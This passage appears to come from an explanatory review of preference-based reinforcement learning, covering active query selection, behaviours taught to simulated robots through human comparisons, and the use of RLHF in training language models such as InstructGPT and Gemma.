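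The ideal rule is impractical because calculating $\pi_y$ takes so much computation. With ten candidate pairs and two possible answers to each, the software would have to train twenty policies before asking one question. If each took a day, as an Atari run did in 2017, that would be twenty days of computing. Disagreement, entropy and information gain are practical because they need only the reward models' predictions.

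### Robots with few features

Active selection works best when the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the edge of the lane. The software can then keep a probability distribution over the weights and update it with Bayes' rule after each answer.

Few answers are needed because there is little to learn. Five weights, each taking one of ten values, give 100,000 possible reward functions. If every question eliminated half of them and the person never made a mistake, 17 answers would identify the right one. Real questions are less efficient, but choosing them well can still take far fewer answers than choosing at random. The tenfold saving that Wilson and colleagues found on mountain car came from a Bayesian method with hand-supplied features.

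In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh and colleagues chose the question that was guaranteed to rule out the most probability, whichever way the person answered. For the three pairs above, the guaranteed amounts are 2%, 50% and 45%, so this rule selects the second pair, the two similar wipes. In *Asking Easy Questions* (2020), Biyik and colleagues used information gain instead, which gives that pair a score of zero and so also spares the person a hard comparison.

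Calculating information gain requires sampling many plausible reward functions from the distribution. Zhou and Biyik (2026) explain in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that this restricted earlier work to reward models with few dimensions, such as linear models. A neural network has thousands of weights, and computing a distribution over all of them takes a lot of computation. Most deep reinforcement learning methods roughly approximate this distribution with a handful of separately trained networks.

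### Mixed results with deep networks

Christiano and colleagues called their disagreement rule a crude approximation, and it did worse than random choice on some tasks in their test. That test used three reward models, with 700 scripted labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game.

Lee and colleagues compared random choice, disagreement and entropy as rules for choosing pairs in PEBBLE, with ten runs for each rule. On the four-legged robot, with 1,400 scripted labels, disagreement and entropy both beat random choice. On the walker and the cheetah, the choice of rule made no difference. On the robot arm tasks, it made little difference for closing a drawer or opening a window, but disagreement and entropy generally did better than random choice on the harder tasks.

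The large label budget may explain part of this. On the walker and the cheetah, PEBBLE with 1,400 labels already matched SAC trained on the true reward, so a better rule for choosing pairs could improve little. The four-legged robot is also more complicated, with 58 numbers in each observation compared with 24 for the walker and 17 for the cheetah, so random pairs may leave more of its reward undetermined.

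The entropy rule's good result on the four-legged robot may also not carry over to human labels, because the teacher was scripted. The rule picks pairs that the reward model scores as close. A script that computes the exact true reward can always determine which of two similar clips is better, and its answer then places a precise limit on the reward. A person may see no difference between the clips and guess.

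### Clips of behaviour the agent has left behind

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose a reason why pairs that seem informative often help so little. PEBBLE selects clips from its memory, which includes behaviour from much earlier in training. The reward models may disagree strongly about clips of the table-cleaning robot flailing on its first day, but the robot no longer flails, so settling the disagreement doesn't help it clean.

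In one illustration, a point has to cross a square to reach a goal in the opposite corner. The scripted teacher answers only eight questions, one at a time, about five-step clips. Choosing clips at random and choosing them by disagreement both often picked clips from places the current policy rarely visited. Selecting only recent clips gave much better performance.

They support the idea with a bound on the error in the agent's value estimates:

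$$\text{average error in } Q\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}+\alpha$$

Here ε is the average error in the learned reward on the steps that the current policy takes, and α is the error from estimating values imperfectly. With γ at 0.99, the first term is 100ε. Errors in the reward for other behaviour do not affect the bound. However, the bound concerns how well the agent can evaluate its current policy. To improve that policy, the agent also needs to know whether actions it rarely takes would be better.

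PEBBLE's standard software chooses pairs from the latest 100 episodes. Hu and colleagues' fix was to choose them at random from only the latest 10 in most tasks, and from the latest 30 or 60 in the robot arm tasks. Their full method, QPA, also takes half of each batch of experience used to train the policy from the recent episodes, and cuts 20 pairs of shorter clips from each labelled pair.

The table shows average returns over five runs with a scripted teacher. PEBBLE and SURF used the disagreement rule.

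| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | SAC with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 | 949 |
| Walker, walking | 150 | 571 | 830 | 862 | 949 |
| Cheetah | 60 | 301 | 379 | 529 | 812 |
| Cheetah | 140 | 499 | 591 | 648 | 812 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 600 | 167 | 342 | 404 | 660 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |

QPA did better on the walker with 60 labels than PEBBLE did with 150. QPA's advantage over SURF is smaller and almost disappears on the walker at 150 labels. In the three robot arm tasks, QPA succeeded in 77% of attempts on average and PEBBLE in 71%, but success rates varied so much between runs that this difference means little.

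QPA also changes how the agent trains, so these scores do not measure the effect of pair selection alone. When Hu and colleagues changed only the selection rule in PEBBLE, performance improved considerably in all three tasks they tested, one with the cheetah and two with the walker at different speeds. This suggests that which part of the memory the clips come from can matter more than how the software scores them. QPA performed worse when 20% or 50% of the pairs came from the whole memory.

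This diagnosis cannot explain why choosing pairs by disagreement did poorly in 2017, though. The 2017 algorithm was on-policy, and Hu and colleagues point out that on-policy methods do not have this problem because their clips come from the current policy. Disagreement more likely did poorly because the uncertainty estimates were bad, or because an informative answer is not always a useful one.

*Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) refines age-based selection with a method called PoLiCER, which instead selects clips by how likely the current policy is to produce the behavior they show. An old clip can therefore still qualify if it resembles what the agent does now.

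Heo and colleagues also warn that asking only about current behaviour can make the guidance too local, cause the reward model to overfit to the earliest answers, and lead the agent to overestimate the value of its actions. PoLiCER uses the value function's outputs to decide when to reset the reward model and the value function. They report that it consistently outperformed existing methods on walking and robot arm tasks. Because PoLiCER includes these resets, the result doesn't measure the effect of the selection rule alone.

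### Information gain for neural networks

Zhou and Biyik try to make information gain practical for a neural network by tracking uncertainty in only a small part of it. A distribution over 5,000 weights needs a table of 25 million numbers to record how the weights vary together. Their method first trains the network on a small set of labelled pairs and finds the 200 directions in which the weights changed most. It then keeps a distribution over positions along those directions, which needs a table of only 40,000 numbers.

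After each answer, the software updates the distribution with an extended Kalman filter, a standard technique for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The filter doesn't have to go back over earlier answers. The software then draws 100 reward models from the distribution to calculate the information gain of candidate pairs. Training was about five times as fast as with an ensemble of five networks.

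Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 datasets of recorded behaviour, including walking robots, mazes and a hand twirling a pen. In each run, a script answered 60 comparisons, with 5 to 10% of the answers deliberately wrong. They repeated each test 12 times and measured how well each reward model predicted comparisons it had not been trained on. Averaged over all tasks, their method did at least as well as four other ways of estimating uncertainty.

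It also did so when it chose pairs at random, so part of the advantage comes from how the method learns from answers. The clearest evidence about selection comes from a comparison of several rules, in which information gain was the only one with which all five methods did at least as well as with random choice. With disagreement and with entropy, which most deep reinforcement learning work had relied on, at least one method did worse.

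Better predictions of preferences did not lead to better policies. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards, all the active methods performed similarly, either matching policies trained on the true reward or falling slightly below them. The experiment therefore shows a saving in the labels needed to predict preferences, but not in the labels needed to train a good policy. With labels from crowd workers, none of the methods predicted preferences well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences among the workers, which a single-peaked distribution cannot represent.

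### Finding the best option and ranking them all

An algorithm that needs to find only one good option can leave much of its uncertainty about the bad ones unresolved. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) estimates uncertainty only in the last layer of the reward network. Its selection rule samples one plausible reward function and picks the option that scores highest under it. The rule then picks a second option by combining a score for how good that option seems with a score for how uncertain the outcome of the comparison is.

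One test of this method used the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem whose lowest point lies in a narrow, curved valley. In two dimensions, the method's final error was 44% lower on average than that of preferential Bayesian optimisation, an older technique that also chooses which comparisons to make. Each method had ten hours. The older one completed only about 850 comparisons in that time, while the new one completed all its allotted comparisons, so the result partly reflects computing speed. In five dimensions, the new method reached the older method's final error with 200 fewer comparisons.

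Over 38 runs in two dimensions, choosing questions by an equal mix of strength and uncertainty required the fewest comparisons, and using either score alone required more. These tests had no baseline with random pairs, so they cannot show how many comparisons active choice saved.

*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) addresses a different problem, ranking a fixed set of options. It adapts the Swiss system from chess, in which players with similar scores meet in each round. The resulting method, Swiss InfoGain, favours pairs whose predicted answer is closest to 50:50, where $p(1-p)$ is highest. This resembles the entropy rule, but it makes more sense in a tournament, because an even prediction in the early rounds usually means that the scores are unknown rather than equal.

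In simulations with 100 items and 100 repetitions, the Swiss InfoGain tournament used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to estimate the items' hidden values better than the tournament did, so the tournament used about 86% fewer comparisons.

That saving probably overstates what a robot's reward model would gain. One hundred items form only 4,950 pairs, so 17,500 random comparisons cover each pair three or four times on average. The items also share no features, so comparing two of them gives no direct information about a third. A reward model for clips can apply what it learns about one wipe to every similar wipe, which makes random pairs less wasteful. No human labels were used in the simulations, and no agent was trained.

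### Information per minute

All these rules measure human effort by the number of answers, but the real limit may be the person's time. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how long crowd workers took to answer three kinds of question about whether words were positive or negative. It then used simulated annotators to count how many questions of each kind it took to train a word classifier to 75% accuracy. The last column multiplies the time per question by the number of questions.

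| Question | Seconds per answer | Questions needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick the most extreme of four words and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Rankings needed by far the fewest questions, but picking one word took slightly less time in total. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues therefore select questions by expected bits per second. This reduced learning time by more than 57% compared with active learning that used only single labels.

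The same problem could arise when people compare clips, although that is a different task from labelling words. If people take longer to judge closely matched clips, a rule that favours such pairs will reduce their time by a smaller fraction than it reduces the number of labels. A fair test would record how long a person takes to give each answer, which can't be measured with a scripted teacher.

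### When random choice is hard to beat

Choosing pairs at random requires only one reward model and no scoring of candidate pairs. It is hard to beat when the label budget is large for the task, as with the walker and the cheetah at 1,400 labels. It can also do well when the candidate clips are already relevant. QPA picks pairs at random from recent episodes, and it outperformed the disagreement rule applied to a longer history of episodes.

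How the labels are collected also affects which pairs to choose. PEBBLE collects up to 140 comparisons at a time. If the software took the 140 pairs with the highest scores, many might show the robot stacking plates, and after the first ten answers the rest would add little information. Random pairs are more varied, and they don't depend on earlier answers, so a company can prepare the whole set in advance and send it to many labellers at once. In a tournament, the pairs in each round depend on the results of the previous one.

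Active selection is easiest to justify when labels are scarce, the software can refit the reward model after every few answers, and the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. Robots with a few known features meet these conditions. With a deep network, it helps to compare active selection against random pairs, using the same method and clips, because gains from a better reward model or newer clips can otherwise be mistaken for gains from choosing better pairs.

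## Tasks for which no good reward function could be written

Most of the experiments so far used benchmark tasks, which already have a reward function that researchers can use to score the agents. Outside such experiments, anyone with a good reward function could train on it and skip the comparisons. Christiano and colleagues say their method would be useful in practice when there is no reward function, and they taught agents three behaviours that no benchmark rewards.

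### Recognising, demonstrating and specifying

A good reward can be missing for different reasons, and each reason calls for different evidence.

People can recognise some goals, such as scrambling an egg, but cannot turn them into a formula over the robot's sensor readings. The robot may also lack the sensors a formula would need. Lee and colleagues list earlier robots that needed accelerometers to detect an opening door, thermal cameras to detect pouring, or motion capture to track objects. A person watching a video needs none of this equipment. To show that comparisons help in such cases, researchers have to show that reasonable attempts at a formula fail or take more work than the comparisons.

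In other cases nobody can demonstrate the goal. The Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, can do a backflip, but no person can show it which torques to apply. This makes imitation difficult, but someone who can't perform a backflip may still be able to write a reward function for it.

In other tasks, somebody has written a reward function, but the agent satisfies it in a way people don't want. Evidence for these tasks has to show that the agent scores well on the written reward, that people dislike what it does, and that training on human comparisons fixes the problem.

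### Behaviours taught with comparisons

The table lists behaviours that people taught to simulated agents. Christiano and colleagues ran the 2017 experiments, Lee and colleagues ran the 2021 experiments using PEBBLE, and Bai and colleagues ran the 2025 experiments using STAR.

| Year | Agent | Behaviour | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Hopper | Repeated backflips | 900 |
| 2017 | Half-Cheetah | Moving forward on one leg | 800 |
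| 2017 | Car in Enduro | Staying level with other cars | about 1,300 |
| 2021 | Cart with a pole | Swinging the pole | 50 |
| 2021 | Four-legged robot | Waving a front leg | 200 |
| 2021 | Hopper | Backflip | 50 |
| 2021 | Walker | Walking on both legs | 200 |
| 2025 | Walker | Marching with a lowered body | 50 |
| 2025 | Cheetah | Prowling | 50 |
| 2025 | Hopper | Backflip | 50 |
| 2025 | Cheetah | High jump | 50 |

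In 2017, the researchers made the comparisons themselves and kept the settings from their benchmark experiments. The Hopper and the Half-Cheetah each took less than an hour of their time. The Hopper learned to consistently flip, land upright and repeat.

The Enduro agent trained for 4 million frames. It stayed almost exactly level with the moving cars for much of each episode, although changes in the background disrupted this. The 1,300 comparisons showed about 65,000 steps of play, or at least 1.6% of the training, so the well-known figure of "less than 1%" does not hold for this task.

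Staying level with other cars is a useful test because it conflicts with the game's goal of overtaking them. Human comparisons taught one agent to pass other cars and another to stay beside them in the same game, so the environment alone cannot explain what the agents learned. Lee and colleagues made a similar check by teaching variations of the same task, such as waving a different leg or spinning in the opposite direction.

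### A backflip with 900 comparisons or 50

The number of comparisons used for the Hopper's backflip fell from 900 in 2017 to 50 in 2021. This drop and the benchmark results suggest that PEBBLE, which reuses past experience and explores before the first comparison, needs far less feedback than the 2017 method. But too much else changed between the two experiments to conclude that PEBBLE is 18 times as efficient.

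Christiano and colleagues (2017) used robots from OpenAI Gym and 1.5-second clips, while Lee and colleagues used simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and 1-second clips. Different people compared the clips, and they may have had different standards. Christiano and colleagues mention consistent flips and upright landings, whereas Lee and colleagues say only that their Hopper performs a backflip.

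Neither number was shown to be a minimum. Christiano and colleagues reported how many comparisons they used but did not report whether 300 would have been enough. Bai and colleagues also used 50 for the backflip, even though STAR did much better than PEBBLE in their benchmark tests with scripted labels, so 50 may be just a convenient round number.

A controlled experiment would use the same Hopper and the same judge for both algorithms. The researchers would define success beforehand, perhaps as nine upright landings in ten attempts, then train each algorithm several times with 50, 200 and 900 comparisons. Lee and colleagues do not report trying their version of the 2017 method on the backflip.

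### The Walker that used one leg

When Lee and colleagues trained the two-legged Walker on the benchmark's hand-written reward, it achieved the maximum score while walking on only one leg. When they used 200 human comparisons instead, it learned to walk more naturally, using both legs.

A reward function can give full marks to a robot that walks on one leg, perhaps because whoever wrote it assumed the robot would use both. A trainer who compares clips doesn't have to anticipate this problem and can prefer the clip in which the robot walks normally.

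A scripted teacher could not have corrected the one-legged walk, because it would rate that walk equal to a two-legged one if both earned the maximum reward. An experiment with scripted labels can therefore show that an agent has learned the benchmark's reward, but not that the reward describes what people want.

The Walker result is still limited evidence. Lee and colleagues show five frames from each agent and do not report how many training runs produced each gait. Another run on the written reward might have produced a two-legged walk by chance. They also give no benchmark score for the agent trained on human comparisons, so it is unclear whether the natural gait was slower.

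An engineer who had seen the one-legged walk could also fix the reward, for example by requiring the feet to touch the ground in turn. The agent might then find another odd gait, and the engineer would have to change the reward again.

The car-racing experiments of Kazantzidis and colleagues show a similar problem. The game gave 10 points for each new piece of track and subtracted 1 for driving on the grass or kerb. An agent trained on this reward earned a return of about 2,800, the highest of any method they tested, but it still drove on the grass. If the penalty applies at every step, an agent that spends nine steps on the grass to reach one more piece of track still gains a point.

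Whether this is a fault depends on where the car will drive. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest that the agents they trained only on comparisons may suit a race, while a city centre would be better served by the more cautious agent that also learned from the labeller's answers about safety. An engineer could also raise the grass penalty, but would have to find a value that gives the right amount of caution.

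### Judging success without a true reward

Christiano and colleagues say that researchers can only judge the behaviour qualitatively when there is no true reward. They described the goal in ordinary language, had a person compare clips with that goal in mind, and published videos of the result. Lee and colleagues and Bai and colleagues also relied on images and videos. None of the three papers reports a success rate for the new behaviours or the number of training runs that succeeded.

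A video can show that an agent did a backflip but not how often training fails, and researchers have an obvious reason to pick a successful run to publish.

The trainers in 2017 and 2021 were the papers' authors. Because they knew how the algorithms worked, they may have been better than other people at rewarding useful intermediate steps, such as a half-turn before the first full flip. Contractors trained the 2017 benchmark agents, but they had written instructions and mostly simple goals. So the experiments do not show that someone without the authors' knowledge could teach a backflip in an hour.

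A video from the training environment can also fail to show what the reward model has learned. Kazantzidis and colleagues tested this by changing the colours in their racing game. Their car still drove well when only the road or only the grass changed colour, but much worse when both did. They think the reward model had linked grey with the road and green with the grass. The 2017 Enduro agent's trouble with changing backgrounds may have a similar cause.

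A more direct test would be to show new people clips from two agents, one trained on comparisons and one on a hand-written reward, without revealing which is which. The share of people who prefer each agent would measure success without a true reward. Researchers often use this method to evaluate language models that write summaries, but none of the three papers reports such a test for the behaviours in the table.

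### Could an expert have written the reward?

Christiano and colleagues say it is unclear how to hand-engineer a reward for their new behaviours, but they report no attempt to do so. A formula seems easy to write for some of the behaviours in the table. The reward for swinging a pole could be its speed of rotation, and the reward for a high jump could be the height of the cheetah's body.

Even the Enduro goal could almost be written as a formula. Labellers received written instructions to avoid clips in which the car passes others or gets passed, and to treat an empty road as acceptable. An engineer could try subtracting one point each time the car passes another or gets passed. The remaining difficulty would be detecting those events.

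A backflip is harder to specify. An engineer might reward backward rotation in the air and add a bonus for landing upright. They would have to weigh the landing against the rotation and prevent the robot from collecting reward by repeatedly throwing itself onto its back. Each correction would require another training run, though a skilled engineer would probably succeed eventually.

The backflip experiments support the claim that less than an hour of human comparisons can replace the work of writing and correcting a reward function, but they do not establish that nobody could write one. To measure how much effort the comparisons save, researchers would also need to time an engineer doing that work.

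The case for comparisons is stronger when the goal is a style of movement. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), hand-crafted rewards for drone manoeuvres agreed with human judgements only 60.7% of the time, whereas guessing would give about 50%. People may judge such a flight by its smoothness and timing, which are difficult to combine in a formula.

That percentage should be interpreted with some caution, because people also disagree with one another, so no reward could match all their judgements, and because two good flights are harder to rank than a good flight and a crash. A drone could still learn to complete the manoeuvre from a reward that often ranks style wrongly. But the percentage does measure how well the written formulas match human judgement, which the backflip experiments did not.

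In *Residual Reward Models*, volunteers comparing clips of a robot arm similarly sometimes disagreed with the benchmark reward. In some pairs, most preferred the lower-scoring clip, even though the totals were on the screen, because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect. This observation covers only a particular kind of pair, so it does not show how often people disagreed with the reward overall.

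Language models strengthen the objection because they can write reward functions easily. *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (2025) combines this ability with preference learning for a four-legged robot. A language model turns a description of the desired gait into several candidate reward functions, the user compares the resulting behaviours, and the method learns a final reward from those comparisons.

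Most people are not experts on how four-legged robots walk, and may struggle to describe a gait before seeing it. Their descriptions are enough to produce reasonable candidates, and comparing these can capture finer differences. Writing a rough reward may therefore reduce the number of comparisons needed, but it does not make them unnecessary.

### Outside participants and physical robots

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 address some of these weaknesses. In *PAWS* (2026), ten non-authors each made 50 comparisons per task on two Meta-World tasks, button pressing and door opening. On the door task, one version of the method significantly outperformed every alternative, and another outperformed all except the Preference Transformer.

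*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) had ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning train agents. The agents reached an average reward of 1,043 with an interface for comparing groups of clips and 648 with one for comparing pairs. The participants found the pairwise interface easier to use.

Both studies provide evidence that people outside the research team can give useful comparisons. However, their tasks already had reward functions, so the studies do not show that outsiders can teach new behaviours. The interface study also counted a participant's choice as a mistake if it disagreed with the true reward, so preferring a two-legged Walker to a slightly higher-scoring one-legged Walker would have counted as a mistake.

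*CRED* (2026) tested reward learning on tabletop and navigation tasks and used the learned rewards on physical robots. Each participant made only six comparisons per task. The researchers measured the correlation between the learned rewards and a ground-truth reward, and used questionnaires.

The researchers could calculate a correlation only because they already had a reward to compare with. They told participants that the robot could cross grass but might use more energy doing so. Participants still had to weigh the options, but they had been told part of what mattered. A high correlation would therefore not show that the method can learn a goal nobody has specified.

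The acrobatic flight experiments come closest to teaching a new behaviour to a physical robot. Policies trained in simulation controlled a real 220-gram quadrotor without further training. The drone flew continuous powerloops (vertical loops) and a vertical figure-eight learned only from preferences. The backflips and gaits in the table were all in simulation.

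## Preference labels in training language models

Preference learning is now best known for its use with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare two written answers instead of two clips.

### From clips to written answers

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Liu and colleagues explain that the prompt serves as the state, the answer as the action, and the model as the policy. Suppose the prompt asks how to get red wine out of an oak table. The model writes two answers, a person picks the better one, and the reward model learns from the choice with the same Bradley-Terry loss as before.

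The policy has already learned to predict the next token in a huge collection of text (pre-training) and then to imitate good answers that people wrote (supervised fine-tuning). Even the first comparisons therefore show two readable answers about wine stains. The robots started from random behaviour, and PEBBLE needed a special exploration phase before its robots did anything worth comparing.

The reward model usually starts from a pre-trained language model too. Researchers replace the last layer, which predicts tokens, with a new one, called a head, that outputs a single number. In the largest version of GPT-3, the layer below the head represents a prompt and its answer as 12,288 numbers. Because the model already learned English in pre-training, the comparisons are needed only to train it to predict which answers people like.

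A robot's reward model scores every step, while a language model's scores only the finished answer. If a 200-token answer gets a low score because of one bad sentence, the reinforcement learning algorithm has to determine which tokens lowered the score. Many methods avoid this problem by treating the whole answer as a single action.

Environment steps matter less for language models because there is no outside environment. The model learns from text it generates, which takes computing time but doesn't wear out equipment as training a robot does. Most claims about sample efficiency in this field are therefore about human labels.

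### The objective and its penalty

In the last stage of training, the policy π learns to maximise

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\hat r(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $\hat r$ is the learned reward. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the old one.

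Suppose the starting model would give a particular answer once in a million attempts, and the trained model gives it once in a thousand. The ratio is 1,000, and its natural logarithm is 6.9. With β at 0.1, the penalty reduces that answer's reward by 0.69.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from settling on one kind of answer, as the entropy bonus did for robots. It also keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, because its scores for very different text may be wrong.

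The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If one answer scores 0.5 more than another and β is 0.1, training should multiply the odds of the better answer by $e^5$, or about 148. In practice β is often smaller. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) reports that values of about 0.01 to 0.02 worked best for InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in 2022. At 0.02, the same difference in score multiplies the odds by about 70 billion. Over a 200-token answer, a 13% increase in the probability of each token is enough to produce that change.

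Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this formula to fit the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. The formula also shows a limit of preference labels. If the starting model would almost never write a particular excellent answer, the trained model may not write it either, and labellers will then have no chance to compare it with other answers.

### Summaries that people preferred

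Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. The supervised models learned to imitate summaries that the posters had written of their own posts, and the preference-trained models then learned from 64,832 human comparisons.

"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" measured how often people preferred a model's summary of a post to the one written by the post's author. A preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) won 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. A preference-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters did better still, winning about 65% of the time after a correction for summary length.

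This is good evidence that comparisons can improve a model beyond the demonstrations it started from, but not that they use human time better than further demonstrations would. The labels took thousands of hours, so the researchers couldn't collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations as a baseline. Even if the total was only 2,000 hours, each comparison took almost two minutes on average, whereas contractors in 2017 needed only seconds to compare two clips.

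Stiennon and colleagues also trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised the models' accuracy at predicting human choices by about 1.1%, while each doubling of model size raised it by about 1.8%. At those rates, going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons raised accuracy by roughly 3%, less than doubling the model size twice would.

Training on preference labels carried over to a new task. Without any training on news, the larger model summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on human-written news summaries. In Atari, by contrast, a frozen reward model sometimes failed even for a new agent in the same game.

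### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to instructions in general. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote answers to some prompts and ranked the models' answers to others. Supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts, the reward model was trained on rankings of answers to 33,000, and reinforcement learning used another 31,000 that needed no labels.

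If a contractor ranked four answers to every one of the 33,000 prompts, the rankings would contain 198,000 pairwise comparisons.

In the best-known result, contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model beat GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the task. But GPT-3 had learned only from raw text, so these figures measure the combined effect of demonstrations and rankings. InstructGPT beat the model trained on demonstrations alone about 73% of the time, which is the fairest estimate of what the rankings and reinforcement learning added.

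Ouyang and colleagues also asked contractors who had supplied no training data to judge the answers. These contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the labellers who had supplied it, so the model had learned more than the habits of particular labellers. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some public language tests, but the researchers largely fixed this by mixing ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning.

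### What more data improves

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 20 models to find out which parts of RLHF improve with more data and computing power. They collected over 200,000 prompts for training the policy. The predicted reward kept rising during training, but the policy's scores on maths and coding tests rose quickly at first and then levelled off.

The prompts in this experiment had no human labels. The policy answered them and a fixed reward model scored the answers, so the result shows only that a policy can learn a limited amount from a fixed reward model. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) cites the result as evidence that RLHF gains little even from substantially more preference data, which the experiment did not test.

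Hou and colleagues trained a reward model on up to 11,000 maths questions, with between 5 and 40 solutions to each, and had it pick the best of several new solutions. Its picks improved almost linearly with the number of different questions, and adding questions helped more than adding solutions to existing ones. However, a program can check answers in maths, so this result does not show how the method scales with human preferences.

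*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method for selecting training prompts. When the researchers raised the share of newly collected data from 10% to 20% or 50%, overall performance fell. They suspect that good training prompts are scarce.

### Collecting labels while the model trains

Most of InstructGPT's comparisons involved answers from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. This is close to offline collection, in which people label the starting model's answers and the policy is then trained against the resulting reward model.

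Offline labels can miss mistakes that matter later. Suppose the starting model's answers about the wine stain differ mainly in whether they tell the user to blot the wine before it dries. After some training, every answer includes that advice. The important difference might then be whether an answer recommends bleach, which can damage oak, but perhaps no labelled pair involved bleach. The 2017 Pong agent had the same problem when it received all its labels at the start of training.

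Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared four ways of collecting labels. They used a nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma, a Google language model, and up to 200,000 prompts with one comparison each.

| Method | Model that writes the answers | When the policy learns from new labels | Answers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | After all the labels are in | Two random ones |
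| Periodic | Latest retrained model | Every 25,600 labels | Two random ones |
| Online | Current model | Every 64 labels | Two at random from sixteen |
| Online with exploration | Current model | Every 64 labels | The most informative two of sixteen |

Periodic training retrains both models from scratch on all the labels so far, so shorter periods require more computation. Online training avoids this by adjusting the existing models slightly after every batch.

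The performance of earlier online methods rose for a while and then collapsed. Stopping early or learning more slowly avoids the collapse, but Asghari and colleagues found that both gave worse results than their own method.

Their remedy is a small change to the policy's training signal. For an answer $Y$ that the reward model compares with $Y'$, the signal is

$$\hat P(Y\succ Y')-\tfrac12+\varepsilon$$

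A positive signal makes the answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If the reward model gives $Y$ an 80% chance of winning, the signal without ε is +0.3 for $Y$ and −0.3 for $Y'$. The researchers call ε an affirmative nudge. Setting it to 0.05 raises the signals to +0.35 and −0.25.

The nudge probably works because lowering an answer's probability is riskier than raising it. A policy can lower the probability of a bad answer indefinitely, and the probability it removes may go to text that nobody has judged. Hou and colleagues stabilised some of their training in a similar way, by shrinking negative rewards and leaving positive ones unchanged.

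The penalty also uses a different reference, a moving average of the policy's own recent weights instead of the starting model. This limits sudden changes but lets the policy move a long way from its starting point over a whole run.

### One hundred extra reward heads

The method finds informative pairs by estimating where its reward model is uncertain. Estimating this with a hundred separate nine-billion-parameter models would take far too much compute, so Asghari and colleagues attach many small heads to one large shared network. The heads add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

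One head gives the ordinary reward estimate. Another hundred alternative estimates each add two small networks to it:

$$\hat r_z(x,y)=\hat r_0(x,y)+p_z(x,y)+d_z(x,y),\qquad z=1,\dots,100$$

The network $p_z$ keeps its random starting weights, while $d_z$ learns from the labels. Where there are plenty of labels, $d_z$ can learn to cancel out $p_z$, so the hundred estimates converge. They still differ where labels are few because the random effect of $p_z$ remains, which makes them less likely to agree by accident about unfamiliar answers.

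For each prompt, the current policy generates sixteen answers, which form 120 pairs. The software calculates all hundred predictions for each pair and selects the pair whose predictions have the highest variance. This selection rule is essentially the ensemble-disagreement rule from 2017.

One prompt asked whether a passage about drinking water was positive or negative. Disagreement was lowest for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and highest for the pair "positive" and "Neutral".

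That rule had mixed results in 2017. Here the heads share a network that already represents the meaning of text, and the software can revise its choices after every 64 answers. Either difference could explain the better result, but no experiment in the paper tests them separately.

### Ten times fewer labels, from a simulator

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the full method matched the win rate of offline training with 200,000 labels, measured against the starting model on 1,000 new prompts.

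The tenfold gain is measured against offline collection, the weakest of the four methods, so a company that already collects labels in rounds would save fewer labels. It also combines the effects of online training, the nudge and the choice of pairs. Asghari and colleagues put earlier gains from active exploration at two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts.

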